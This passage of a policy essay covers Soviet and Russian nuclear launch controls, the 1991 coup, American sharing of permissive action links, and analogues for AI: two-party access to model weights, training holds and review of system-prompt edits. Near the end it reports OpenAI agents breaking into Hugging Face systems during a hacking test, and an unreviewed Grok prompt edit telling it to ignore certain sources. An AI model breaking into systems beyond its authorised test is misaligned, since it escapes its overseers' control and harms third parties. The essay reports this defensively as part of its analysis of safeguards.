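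In peacetime, Podvig writes, the missiles and their control systems are physically incapable of carrying out a launch order. A launch in response to an attack would go through four steps:

1. The early-warning system raises an alarm. The duty officer at the General Staff's central command post then calls the leaders over a secure conference network called Kavkaz.
2. If the leaders agree, they send a "preliminary command". This connects the channels that can carry a launch order, but it does not launch anything.
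3. The command post waits for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on the country's own territory.
4. The leaders may then order a launch. The General Staff sends the order out with a code that proves it is genuine and the codes that release the missiles.

According to Blair (1993) in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, the General Staff holds the unlock codes to keep lower levels of command from launching without authority. American crews now also need a code from outside, but they still have to turn their keys. The Soviet centre could fire some silo missiles by remote command, without the crew. The same equipment therefore protected Moscow against both unauthorized launches by a crew and a crew's refusal to launch when ordered.

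According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of a 2001 book that Podvig edited, the Soviet launch order could not go out unless the early-warning system had reported a missile attack. For a first strike, someone at the central command post would have had to create the attack signal by hand, on the orders of both the supreme commander and the defence minister. If this account is right, the Soviet Union already had something close to the second official whom Betts and Waxman want to add to an American first strike, with an electrical system to enforce it. However, the Soviet leader presumably had a large say in who became defence minister, so the check had the same weakness as the American proposal.

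The chapter also warns that it relies on a few published reports, chiefly Blair's, and that there is "almost no information" about the Russian system. Experts disagree even about when the Soviet Union planned to fire. Blair writes that the Soviet Union copied the American policy of launching on warning, and the 2001 chapter treats that as a main option. Podvig now believes that Soviet leaders meant to wait for explosions, partly because their radars could not give them enough warning to fire sooner. They could still retaliate after an attack. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 percent of mobile missile launchers would survive, but that these could destroy 80 targets in the United States.

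How dangerous the false alarms were depends partly on which side of this dispute is right. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported several American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, judged the alarm false, and he later explained why to David Hoffman, author of the Cold War history *The Dead Hand*. Many accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. Podvig thinks others would have recognized the mistake too, and that even if they had not, the leaders would at most have issued the preliminary command.

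Soviet officers did not always obey automatically either. In the mid-1970s a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate the land-based missiles. Only one division obeyed. The others worked out that the order was a mistake. This was fortunate, but it might have alarmed planners concerned with the "always" side of the always/never problem.

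### The Cheget and who must agree

Soviet and Russian leaders give their permission through the Cheget, a portable terminal in a briefcase. In *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin, 2004), Valery Yarynich, a Russian specialist on nuclear command, says its purpose is "to prepare and issue authorization for the use of nuclear weapons". The Cheget is part of Kazbek, the communications system that links everyone involved in commanding the strategic forces. A retired colonel whose account appears on the blog Russian Defense Policy dates the briefcase to the 1970s, under Leonid Brezhnev.

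Officers of the General Staff operate the president's terminal and travel with him. The other two terminals belong to the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. The total of three is fairly well established, since the officer in charge of the president's terminal testified to it in 1991, but how many of the three have to agree is much less clear.

Cryptographers often repeat the claim that Russia used "two-out-of-three" control of its nuclear weapons in the early 1990s. *A Novel Approach for Verifiable Secret Sharing by using a One Way Hash Function* (2012), for example, cites *Time* magazine for it. The three parties were supposedly the president, the defence minister and the defence ministry. The claim is popular because it offers a dramatic real example of a threshold scheme. But the list is odd, since the minister runs the ministry. The third party was probably the chief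 of the General Staff, and someone may have inferred the rule from the fact that there were three nuclear briefcases.

A true two-of-three rule would let the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff authorize a launch without the president, a strange choice for a system designed around the fear of disloyal officers. It would also conflict with what Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who headed the General Staff division responsible for the president's terminal, told prosecutors. He said that disconnecting that terminal disabled the whole command system. Podvig believes that all three men had to be on the conference call, and in the 2001 chapter the supreme commander decides on the advice of the other two.

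Yet Yuri Maslyukov, who headed the commission that supervised the Soviet defence industry, said that the General Staff could launch a retaliatory strike without the president's authorization. The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?* offers a way to reconcile this with Boldyrev's testimony by separating "authorizing" controls, such as the briefcase, from "enabling" controls, the codes that let a missile fire. It compares the two to legal ownership and physical possession. The president's terminal may have been essential to a proper authorization while the General Staff had the means to launch without one. Blair similarly wrote in 1993 that the military establishments of both superpowers had custody of all the codes needed to order an all-out attack.

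The evidence therefore suggests that the rule requires the president and at least one other person to agree, but that the General Staff could physically break it. The two-of-three claim needs a better source before it is included in any list of real threshold schemes.

### Perimeter

If only a few people at the centre can release the missiles, an enemy who kills them may prevent any retaliation. The United States addressed this risk through predelegation, while the Soviet Union dug deep command bunkers and built Perimeter, a backup system for sending the launch order.

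American intelligence watched an exercise of Perimeter on 13 November 1984 without at first realizing what it was. Blair pieced together the details from Russians who had designed and operated the system and from American officials. A simulated war room in Leningrad sent a message to a radio station near Moscow, which passed a launch order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. In flight, the rocket's transmitter relayed the order to a large missile in Kazakhstan, which launched from its silo 40 minutes after the rocket and headed for a test range on the Kamchatka peninsula.

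In a real war, a reserve command post could use Perimeter in this way only if the leaders had given permission in advance, probably along with the preliminary command, the post had lost contact with them and with the General Staff, and sensors had registered nuclear explosions on the country's territory. The command rockets would then fly over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, broadcasting the launch order and the codes, and missiles in silos could launch without their crews.

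The United States also had communications rockets, six of them at a base in Missouri. A missile crew would record the launch order by reading it aloud, and the rocket would broadcast the recording to other crews, who still had to carry out the order themselves.

According to Podvig, Perimeter, often called the "Dead Hand," never ran in an automatic mode. Soviet documents show that officials discussed such a mode in the 1980s and thought of warning the adversary whenever they switched it on, but the idea lacked support among the leadership. An early plan would have let the leader start a countdown that would end in a launch unless someone stopped it, and officials rejected it because they might have been unable to stop the countdown. Perimeter is still often described as a machine that would start a nuclear war on its own. Blair came close to this description in 1993, when he wrote that a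 small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was fully automated.

Blair and Podvig agree that there are people in the bunker but disagree about whether those people make a decision or only follow a procedure. Podvig has the better evidence, since he relies on documents and Blair relies mainly on interviews. But even Podvig does not know how much freedom the operators would have.

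One safety advantage of Perimeter is that a leader who trusts it can wait to find out whether a warning is false, because his own death would not prevent retaliation. Unlike predelegation, it also gives nobody outside the centre the power to launch in ordinary times. In a crisis, though, the team in the reserve post gains that power. The last two conditions are also vulnerable to a common-cause failure, because a single accidental nuclear explosion near Moscow might set off the sensors and cut the lines to the leadership at the same time.

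### The August 1991 coup

In August 1991 the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, was on holiday at Foros in Crimea. Nine General Staff officers had come with him to run his terminal, working three at a time in a guesthouse about a hundred metres from where he was staying. On 18 August a group that included the vice president, the defence minister and the head of the KGB moved to depose him. The officers' later testimony to prosecutors, translated by Tsypkin, records in unusual detail what happened to the briefcase.

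At 16:32 every line in the guesthouse went dead except a radio telephone to a nearby exchange, where the operator said there had been a breakdown. A few minutes later a KGB general took the senior duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Vladimir Kirillov, to see Valentin Varennikov, the commander of the ground forces and one of the plotters. Varennikov said that the communications were supposed to be off and would stay off for 24 hours, and that Gorbachev knew. Kirillov then asked the head of the KGB's bodyguard directorate, who told him it was none of his business. Kirillov's direct line to Gorbachev was also dead.

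In Moscow, Boldyrev heard soon after 17:00 that the link had failed and that someone was looking into it. At 7:45 the next morning a duty officer told him that a rock slide near Foros had damaged the cable. By then he had heard on the radio that an "Emergency Committee" had taken power, and he doubted the officer's explanation. At 8:30 his superior at the General Staff, General Denisov, ordered him to bring the terminal and its officers back to Moscow.

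Boldyrev couldn't reach them until the KGB allowed the call. Colonel Vasil'ev, the head of the nine-man team, had arrived for the morning change of shift knowing nothing, because the officers had no radio, television or telephone in their lodgings. A border guard turned him away and gave him a transistor radio so he could find out what was going on. By 14:00 the duty crew had left the president's compound with the terminal, and at 19:40 they flew to Moscow in the president's aircraft. The terminal's memory had already been wiped, so it was useless to anyone who took it.

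This left two working terminals, one with the defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, who was a plotter, and one with the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseev. Tsypkin says Moiseev also supported the coup, but the Los Angeles Times (1991) printed a correction saying that nobody had established this, and Gorbachev denied it. According to Yarynich, whom Tsypkin cites, operators in Moscow switched off both terminals once Gorbachev's had disappeared. Moiseev told an Italian newspaper that he had instead changed the codes and made all three briefcases useless. Under the succession rules, the vice president, Gennady Yanaev, who was drunk throughout the coup, should have received a backup terminal, but there is no evidence that he did.

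The commanders of the rocket forces, the navy and the air force doubted that the coup would succeed, and they reportedly agreed to keep the plotters from giving orders to the nuclear forces. R. W. Johnson, in a book review quoted on the blog Vukutu, credits General Y. P. Maksimov of the rocket forces with the agreement. Tsypkin attributes the account of the agreement only to "well-informed sources", so it is less certain than the events at Foros, which several witnesses described under questioning.

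Gorbachev, who had the legal authority to use the Soviet arsenal, had no connection to it for more than three days. He got his terminal back when he returned to Moscow in the early hours of 22 August. The National Interest argued that the confusion made an unauthorized launch less likely, because the procedures needed codes from more than one authority. That is probably true of the briefcases, but it is less reassuring about the General Staff if Maslyukov was right that it could act without the briefcases. The prosecutor, Valentin Stepankov, concluded that the top generals of the army and the KGB had controlled the nuclear forces throughout.

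In 1991, the KGB was among the plotters who cut Gorbachev off, which they did without having to break a code. The KGB ran his telephones and guarded his gates, and the General Staff officers went along with it. Soviet leaders had long used the KGB to watch the army, and Tsypkin traces the officers' compliance to decades of fear of the secret police.

### From Gorbachev to Putin

Senator Sam Nunn asked Gorbachev about control of the weapons on 2 September 1991 and "was not reassured", according to the National Security Archive (2021). By mid-September, Gorbachev had appointed a commission to find out whether the plotters could have launched an attack and to design new safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gorbachev Asks New Safeguards on A-Arms Use* (1991). The Soviet Union ended that December.

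The changes that followed mostly affected the president's protection. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, broke up the KGB. Vladimir Putin later returned several of its parts to its main successor, the FSB, but did not give it control of the leadership's bodyguards, communications or bunkers. In 2004 Tsypkin knew of no changes to the nuclear command system. The main security service would now find it much harder to cut off a president, but the people who guard him could still plot against him.

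The equipment decayed in the 1990s. Blair reported to the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States that thieves had dug up communications cables for their metal, that utilities had cut off power to nuclear installations over unpaid bills, and that some equipment had switched to combat mode for no apparent reason. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control* adds that the central system could still block an accidental launch, and Russian officials denied that their controls were weakening.

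The Cheget briefcase had also become a political symbol. After Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket in January 1995, Yeltsin announced that he had used his Cheget. A general who had been on duty told Blair that the alarm was over before anyone contacted Yeltsin, and that Yeltsin then re-enacted the event to look tough during the war in Chechnya. Podvig also doubts Yeltsin's story.

The basic structure seems to have survived. Leonid Ryabikhin, writing for the Nautilus Institute, describes the Kazbek system and its three briefcases as current, with the rocket forces' central command post in a bunker 30 metres underground near Moscow. Putin urged officials in 2020 to keep upgrading nuclear command, however modern it already was (The Moscow Times, 2020). Russia's published doctrine has become more worrying. The 2020 version allows nuclear use on "reliable data" that ballistic missiles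 are on their way, and the 2024 version extends this to a massive attack by aircraft and other weapons. Podvig suspects this is partly meant to keep adversaries guessing. If Russia did plan to launch on warning, it would give up the pause for confirmation that made Soviet false alarms less dangerous.

### Tighter below, more exposed at the centre

In September 1991 Blair told a Senate panel that Soviet safeguards were "much more stringent" than those of any other nuclear power, including the United States (Los Angeles Times, 1991). The American record up to then supports his comparison. Until 1977 Minuteman crews had the enabling code in their launch centres, and in 1991 American submarines still carried everything their crews needed for a launch. Blair also wrote in *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993) that the Soviet system was substantially vulnerable to attack.

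The two findings are connected because when fewer people can release the weapons, an enemy has to kill fewer people to prevent a launch. Russia may have reduced that danger by giving up some control. The CIA warned in the 1990s that Russia might have spread its unlock codes fairly widely among reserve command posts.

A centralized system also gives more power to anyone who captures the centre. Plotters who controlled the General Staff's codes and the Perimeter rockets could fire many silo missiles without the crews' cooperation. In an American command centre, they would still need crews to turn their keys, though the crews would probably comply if the codes matched.

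## Whether to share the locks with rivals

Each superpower designed its own nuclear controls, but a failure in either country endangered both. An unauthorized launch could destroy the other side's cities, and in a crisis a government might mistake an accidental explosion for an attack. Since the early 1960s, American officials have therefore had to decide several times whether to help other nuclear powers lock their weapons, and they have not been consistent. *Keep your enemies safer*, by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024), lists Britain, France, the Soviet Union and Russia among the countries that received American help with nuclear safety and security. The United States withheld key techniques from China and Pakistan.

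### Arguments for and against helping

Agnew, who proposed the coded lock after touring NATO bases, wanted to help every nuclear power get it. "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this," he said in 2007, giving India, Pakistan, China and Iran as examples. Most military aid makes the recipient more dangerous to its enemies, but a lock doesn't increase the number or power of its weapons. The recipient's government can still order their use, while a thief or a rebel general would find them harder to use. Bellovin similarly noted that people worry more about rogue users within a country than about the country itself.

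Opponents reply that sharing the locks looks like approval. A government deciding whether to build nuclear weapons might conclude that the United States would eventually accept them and even lend its engineers. This objection is strongest for a country that has only just shown it has the bomb, as Pakistan did with its tests in 1998, and weak for China, which built a bomb without such encouragement and first tested one in 1964.

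Feaver has objected that better locks might also lead a recipient to handle its weapons less cautiously. Something like this happened in NATO, where American generals accepted locks partly because they could then keep weapons nearer the front. The loss of caution could be even greater in Pakistan. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (2007), the country had about 60 warheads and reportedly stored their nuclear cores apart from the conventional explosives, and both apart from the missiles and aircraft, so anyone who wanted a working weapon would have had to collect the parts first.

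Suppose, purely for illustration, that Pakistan assembled its weapons for five days a year, that they were at risk of misuse only on those days, and that a lock cut the daily risk by 90 percent. If the government then felt safe enough to keep the weapons assembled all year, the number of risky days would rise 73-fold (365 ÷ 5). The yearly risk would be

73 × 0.1 = 7.3

times what it was without the lock. To avoid making things worse, the lock would have to cut the daily risk by at least 98.6 percent. If Pakistan kept its weapons in pieces as before, the same lock would cut the yearly risk by nine-tenths. The benefit therefore depends on what the recipient does next, which the helper cannot control.

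Explaining a lock could also expose secrets. The United States has offered details of PALs to other nuclear powers but still keeps them highly classified. Officials may mainly want to keep the details from terrorists and from countries without nuclear weapons, who would gain most from learning to use a stolen bomb. Another possible reason is that a lock's design may reveal something about the weapon. That seems unlikely for a simple coded switch, but a barrier that detects tampering has to fit around the weapon's parts, so explaining it fully might require describing those parts too.

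An official who approves the help also takes a political risk. Critics can accuse him of arming a rival if something goes wrong, and nobody will know if the help prevents a disaster.

Even an ally could wait a long time for American help. The generals' revolt in Algeria in 1961 gave the United States good reason to care about French controls. In 1971 John Morse, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, commented on proposals to cooperate with France on weapon safety. He thought the United States should always work on the subject with interested allies, and occasionally even with potential enemies, and he found it "hard to understand why we have not pressed this matter before".

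### Simple and complex technology

Earlier explanations of this record focused on how the state that could help weighed the benefit of safer foreign weapons against the risks and political drawbacks of sharing. Ding also asks whether engineers could pass the technology on if their governments wanted them to, and argues that this depends on how complex the technology is.

The basic idea of a PAL, that a coded switch can interrupt a weapon's arming circuits, is easy to convey. Competent weapons engineers who learn it can design their own version without seeing an American blueprint or telling the Americans anything about their weapons.

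A modern lock is harder to share because designers integrate it with the weapon, along with devices that detect tampering and disable the warhead. Building one takes tacit knowledge, which engineers learn from practice and cannot fully write down. John Kane at Sandia defeated a prototype switch that government code specialists had failed to defeat, which shows how much such knowledge can matter. To pass on this knowledge, engineers from both countries have to work together without giving away secrets about their own weapons. Ding argues that this takes trust, which they build through close technical cooperation.

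The recipient also has to trust the supplier. Because a lock is built to stop a weapon from working, a foreign one might contain a backdoor, a hidden way for its makers to disable the weapon. To rule this out, a government would have to build its own lock or understand the foreign one well enough to inspect every part, and reading a manual would not be enough.

Ding tests his theory on four cases, using archives and interviews:

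| Recipient | Period | Technology | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared |

### Testing the theory against motives

The Soviet case shows that hostility alone does not prevent a country from helping its rival. The superpowers had crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1961 and 1963, yet the United States still shared basic ideas about locks with the Soviet Union. American motives can also explain this, however, because the Soviet Union already had a nuclear arsenal, so helping it would not reward a newcomer, and its mistakes could do the United States more harm than any other country's.

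Comparing Russia and China is more useful, because both had been nuclear powers for decades when American weapons scientists began formal exchanges with them in 1994. The scientists worked on storing and monitoring nuclear material and on verifying disarmament. They agreed on security guidelines in advance and mostly discussed procedures and general techniques, which helped them avoid revealing particular designs.

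China seems to have been a willing recipient. Siegfried Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recalls that China came late to nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety and was "eager to learn". According to Bellovin, China asked for PAL technology in the 1990s. The exchange with China ended in 1999, while the Russian exchange continued for years. That same year, a House committee led by Christopher Cox published a report on alleged Chinese espionage.

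This fits Ding's theory, since five years may have been too short to build the necessary trust. It fits a political explanation just as well, because the espionage scandal made any help to Chinese weapons engineers politically very risky for American officials. The United States also had a more urgent reason to help Russia, whose nuclear forces were short of money after the Soviet Union collapsed. Trust and politics are difficult to separate in these cases, because politicians decide whether the engineers may meet.

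Pakistan offers a better test of motives, because America's motives changed abruptly during the period Ding studied. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States urgently wanted to keep Pakistani weapons away from terrorists. According to *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile*, it provided training and equipment worth about $100 million. That was about 1 percent of American assistance to Pakistan over the same period. Yet through 2003 the United States still withheld the complex technology that Ding studied. As his theory would predict, the much stronger motive led only to other kinds of help.

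But American law also limited what the United States could offer, and Pakistan would not accept every kind of help. In November 2007 *The New York Times* reported on the secret aid. Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007) carried the reply of Pakistan's Foreign Office, which complained of a "distorted picture" and said that its "red lines" on such cooperation had always been clear. The Foreign Office also said Pakistan was learning from other countries' best practices. A government that worries about foreign interference with its weapons can accept advice and fences much more easily than a device inside a warhead.

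Pakistan could also improve its controls without foreign locks. The Congressional Research Service reports that Pakistan overhauled its command structures after September 2001 and set up personnel security programmes and export controls after revelations in 2004. Outsiders can do little to check whether it has also fitted coded locks of its own design.

Ding's four cases leave some combinations untested. The United States never withheld a simple technology in these cases, and it never transferred a complex one without years of contact between laboratories. Refusing to share the simple idea of PALs would have had little effect by the 1990s, because books and journals had described them for years. But those publications could not help Pakistani engineers build a modern lock into their own warheads.

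The evidence supports Ding's claim that good intentions are not enough to transfer complex technology. It is less clear how much complexity matters compared with politics, because France, China and Pakistan each had to wait for the technology or go without it for both political and technical reasons.

### Moscow's refusal in 1971

Bellovin's note that Moscow turned down lock technology in 1971 is probably compatible with Ding's account of the United States successfully sharing it with the Soviet Union a decade earlier, because the two concern different things. Between 1961 and 1963 the United States conveyed basic ideas, which it could do without Soviet agreement. In 1971 it offered technology, which the Soviet Union could refuse.

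Moscow had good reasons to decline. American locks had become more complex by 1971, and accepting one would have meant relying on an enemy's engineers for Soviet weapons to work. The exchanges that later built trust between American and Russian weapons scientists were more than twenty years away. Moscow was also developing its own command system. Its stated preference for "people watching people" may have been sincere, but it was also a polite way to refuse a device it had no reason to trust.

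Hearing about locks did not lead the Soviet Union to install them quickly. Podvig writes that it relied on codes and the ordinary chain of command, and that its weapons received blocking devices "much later." It is unclear whether the American ideas influenced those devices. Ding's case shows that the United States could pass on a simple idea during the Cold War, as his theory predicts. It would take separate evidence to show that sharing the idea made Soviet weapons safer in the 1960s.

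The Soviet Union shared little in return. According to Podvig, it never tried to explain to the United States how much its launch procedures relied on delay, retaliation and protection against an attack on the leadership. This was a missed opportunity, because Americans who knew that Soviet leaders meant to wait for nuclear explosions would have had less reason to fear a hasty launch. But Podvig doubts that the Americans would have believed such an explanation. Washington was very sceptical when Moscow promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first. A description of one's own controls reassures a rival only if the rival can check it.

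### A permissive action link for AI

Jason Matheny, who became head of the American research organization RAND in 2022, has called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI". The phrase could mean a technical control that keeps unauthorized people from using a powerful AI system, or a control that the United States would want its rivals to have too, as it did with nuclear locks. The two ideas need different work, since a company could lock its own system well in a way that no rival would be able or willing to copy.

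Matheny was also a member of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. In 2021, the commission recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China. A rival could make this promise without American technology, so it is even easier to share than the idea of a coded switch. But like the Soviet promise of 1982, it would be hard to verify.

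RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the history of PALs more directly, arguing that the United States may again want to make its competitors safer for its own safety. But it warns that helping China make its AI safer could also advance China's AI capabilities. It therefore suggests that "the safer bet may be avoiding cooperation on technical matters" and concentrating instead on risk-management protocols or incident reporting.

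Ding's distinction helps show which AI safety techniques rivals could share in this way. A technique resembles a simple lock if one side can explain it in general terms and the other can build its own version. It resembles an integrated lock if the two sides must examine each other's systems or exchange detailed engineering knowledge. The table applies this test to some examples.

| Technique | Closer to | Main difficulty in sharing it |
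|---|---|---|
| Two-party authorization for sensitive requests | Simple lock | The rival may not adopt it or enforce it |
| Risk-management protocols | Simple lock | Outsiders may be unable to check compliance |
| Incident reporting | Simple lock | A detailed report may reveal weaknesses |
| Published tests for dangerous behaviour | Mostly a simple lock | The best testing methods may reveal how to bring out dangerous abilities |
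| Joint testing of the most advanced models | Integrated lock | Testers need access to the model |
| Training a model to refuse unauthorized requests | Integrated lock | The methods depend on how developers train the model and may also make it more capable |
| Locks built into AI chips | Integrated lock | The recipient may suspect a backdoor |

Two-party authorization is probably the easiest of these to share. Anyone can explain in a paragraph why a second employee should approve a request to copy a model's weights, without revealing anything about the model, and a rival company could write its own software to enforce the rule. But as the Soviet case showed, a rival can understand such a rule and still not use it.

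A coded switch never made a nuclear weapon more powerful, but a developer that learns how to train an AI model to follow restrictions reliably may also learn how to make it follow other instructions reliably, which customers and armed forces would both value. The argument for sharing nuclear locks therefore does not apply to every technique that developers call safety research.

The owner of a technology can sometimes share one part and keep another. Intelsat, an international satellite organization founded in 1964, spread ground stations around the world but kept satellite launches under central control, because countries could have used launch sites for missiles. But in 1972 the American defense secretary, Melvin Laird, objected even to selling ground stations to China, because they would improve its military communications. AI developers could similarly share the design of an approval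 system or a safety test without sharing the model, but they would have to consider what else the recipient could do with what they shared.

Publishing a design can reduce the fear of backdoors. That fear is reasonable, because intelligence agencies have subverted the process of setting encryption standards. The United States chose the Advanced Encryption Standard, a widely used encryption method, through an open competition in which cryptographers from many countries attacked the candidates, so users did not have to rely on the American government's assurance that the method was sound. Open publication would suit a protocol or an approval system for AI. It would suit an integrated control less well, because outsiders might need to inspect the chips or the model as well as the published design.

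Avoiding technical cooperation, as RAND prefers, reduces the risk of helping a competitor but may make later cooperation harder. If Ding is right, engineers who have never worked together will struggle to transfer a complex safeguard when their governments want them to. RAND acknowledges that a record of contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. Talks about incident reports might build some of the necessary trust, but perhaps not among the engineers who would have to transfer the safeguard.

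The experience with China suggests a compromise in which the two governments start with dangers that both want to avoid and can work on without revealing their most advanced systems. From 2014 to 2020, a Stanford centre worked with Chinese nuclear experts on subjects including security against nuclear and radiological terrorism. Brandt and Hecker (2023), in *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China*, write that this work built on long relationships between scientists in the two countries. A comparable project for AI might study how to stop criminals from misusing older models, or how each side could verify the other's promises about its AI without seeing its secrets.

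Such contacts can continue after relations between governments worsen. NTI (2026) reports that strategic competition has derailed official American and Chinese engagement on nuclear security. Experts from both countries still met in July 2026 at a nuclear security centre outside Beijing that the two governments had opened ten years earlier. They could exchange ideas and maintain relationships, but not commit their governments to anything.

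Feaver's objection also applies to AI. A company with better safeguards might release a more powerful system sooner or let it act with less supervision. If a shared safeguard halved the chance of a serious failure in each use of a system, but led the rival to use the system three times as often, the expected number of failures would rise by half. A government offering safety technology to a rival would therefore want to know how the rival planned to use its systems, and might ask for limits on that use in return.

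## What locks and dual control look like for AI systems

A "Permissive Action Link for AI", in Matheny's phrase, would have to lock something. The designers of a nuclear weapon know which electrical path leads to its one dangerous use. An AI model has many uses, and people can direct it from at least five places:

- **Model weights**, which let anyone who holds a copy run the model and alter it.
- **Training and fine-tuning**, which shape how the model behaves. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples.
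- **Standing instructions**, or the system prompt, which the developer gives a deployed model before any user types a request.
- **Safeguards**, such as filters that block dangerous answers. Someone with the right permissions can switch them off.
- **Computing power**, which limits how large a model someone can train and how many copies they can run.

The table shows what a lock or a second approver would do at each point. Most of its "in use" entries are based on the companies' own descriptions.

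| Point of control | What a lock or second approver would do | In use | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Refuse access until a second person agrees | Two-party authorization; limits on outgoing data | Weights that only approved chips can decrypt |
| Training and fine-tuning | Hold a run or a code change until others have reviewed it | Review of some code changes; runs held back by the developer | Board votes at fixed checkpoints; separate teams for each stage |
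| Standing instructions | Hold an edit until a reviewer approves it | Internal review; published prompts | Auditors who verify what developers publish |
| Safeguards | Keep a filter on unless several people agree to remove it | Vetting of users; staged access to dangerous functions | Approval by several people for any use of an unguarded model |
| Computing power | Stop a large job that lacks the required signatures or licence | Developers' internal controls | Chips that need several signatures, a licence or a guarantee processor |

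### Access to model weights

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described its two-party control in a 2025 report on the protections it calls the ASL-3 standard. An employee who needs access to model weights proves their identity with a physical security key, gives a reason, and gets a second person to authorize that request. An attacker who takes over one employee's account therefore still needs a second person's authorization. The permission expires after a limited time.

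OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, a post from the period of GPT-4, describes a similar system in which several people must approve a request before anyone can reach storage that holds weights, and this permission also expires. Two news articles repeat OpenAI's account of the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports stronger protection of the weights, and Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* adds that the company encrypts its checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model.

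These systems are weaker than a nuclear no-lone zone in one respect. The second person approves a request but does not have to stay and watch what the first person does with the access. Logs and automatic alerts may reveal misuse, but perhaps only after someone has copied the weights.

Encryption alone cannot protect a model's weights. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* explains that weights are files a developer must decrypt and load onto machines before anyone can use them. Those machines are often connected to the internet because customers and researchers need access to the model. A commercial model must stay unlocked to earn money, unlike a nuclear weapon, which can deter an enemy without ever being unlocked.

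Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. As an illustration, if the weights took up one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte a second, copying them out would take about eleven and a half days. This delay is a form of use control because it gives the company time to notice the theft and stop it. Anthropic called these limits preliminary in 2025.

Anthropic's standard for protection covers "basic insiders", defined as people without access to the systems that process weights. It excludes "sophisticated insiders", who have standing access or can request temporary access, even though they are the people who use the two-party system. A second approver may well stop some of them, but Anthropic did not promise that its defences would. The Pentagon's reliability program, by contrast, concentrates on people who have access to weapons.

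Anthropic also said it was still "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. Exceptions were among the main weaknesses of nuclear locks too.

By Anthropic's own account, outside auditors reviewed an early design of these protections and suggested important improvements, and the company holds several security certifications and hires specialists to attack its systems. A forum post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that the weights are probably not safe from corporate spies at the cloud companies that host them, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The post is based on public commitments rather than an audit, but it identifies people who might be able to get the weights without an Anthropic employee's approval.

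### Training and fine-tuning

An employee who can change how a model is trained can alter what it does for everyone, without stealing the weights.

The simplest defence is to have a second person review the code. Anthropic requires additional reviews for some changes to the code that handles its weights and security systems. Programmers must sign their changes cryptographically, and particular teams are responsible for the most critical parts. Claude helps to review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files, which makes a second review easy enough to use often. But if Claude also wrote the change, the author and the reviewer could both miss the same flaw, which would be a common-cause failure.

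Customers who fine-tune a model could also remove its safeguards, deliberately or by accident. Under its baseline standard, Anthropic filters customers' training examples for harmful material and then tests whether the fine-tuned model still refuses harmful requests. It turns these checks off only in a few low-risk cases involving its own personnel, and it negotiates each case separately. The checks don't help once a model's weights are public, because anyone can then fine-tune a copy on their own machines.

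In 2026, OpenAI made training subject to approval after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then examined the workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. The company says the work caused great cost and delay.

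OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer. OpenAI restarted one large run on 28 August, after new security requirements took effect. By this account, OpenAI both imposed and lifted the hold, so the arrangement was closer to a commander's order than to a rule requiring a second party's consent.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a real second party for a project that does not yet exist, a single American government effort to build AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. Engineers would have to present evidence of safety to a board of technical experts, and a supermajority would have to approve each step. The checkpoints would come before the main training begins, after it ends, before staff use the model internally, and before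 the model gets access to new systems or data.

Stopping a run would be much easier than continuing it. Any member of the technical staff could halt a run through a designated colleague who would have to comply, and extending the halt would require agreement from increasingly senior people. In Minuteman squadrons, inhibiting a launch is similarly easier than launching. The drawback is also similar, because someone who wanted to sabotage the project could keep raising false alarms. This is why Hastings-Woodhouse wants senior approval for any pause longer than an hour.

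### The changes to Grok's instructions

Every conversation with a deployed chatbot starts from its system prompt, so one short edit to that prompt can change the answers millions of people receive without changing the model's weights. Two incidents in 2025 at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, show how easily a person could make such an edit.

In February, users of xAI's chatbot, Grok, found a line in its prompt telling it to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI reversed it. Babuschkin said that Musk had not been involved and that the system was working as it should, since users could read the prompt. VentureBeat reported that a former xAI engineer publicly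 asked whether people could really change the prompt without review.

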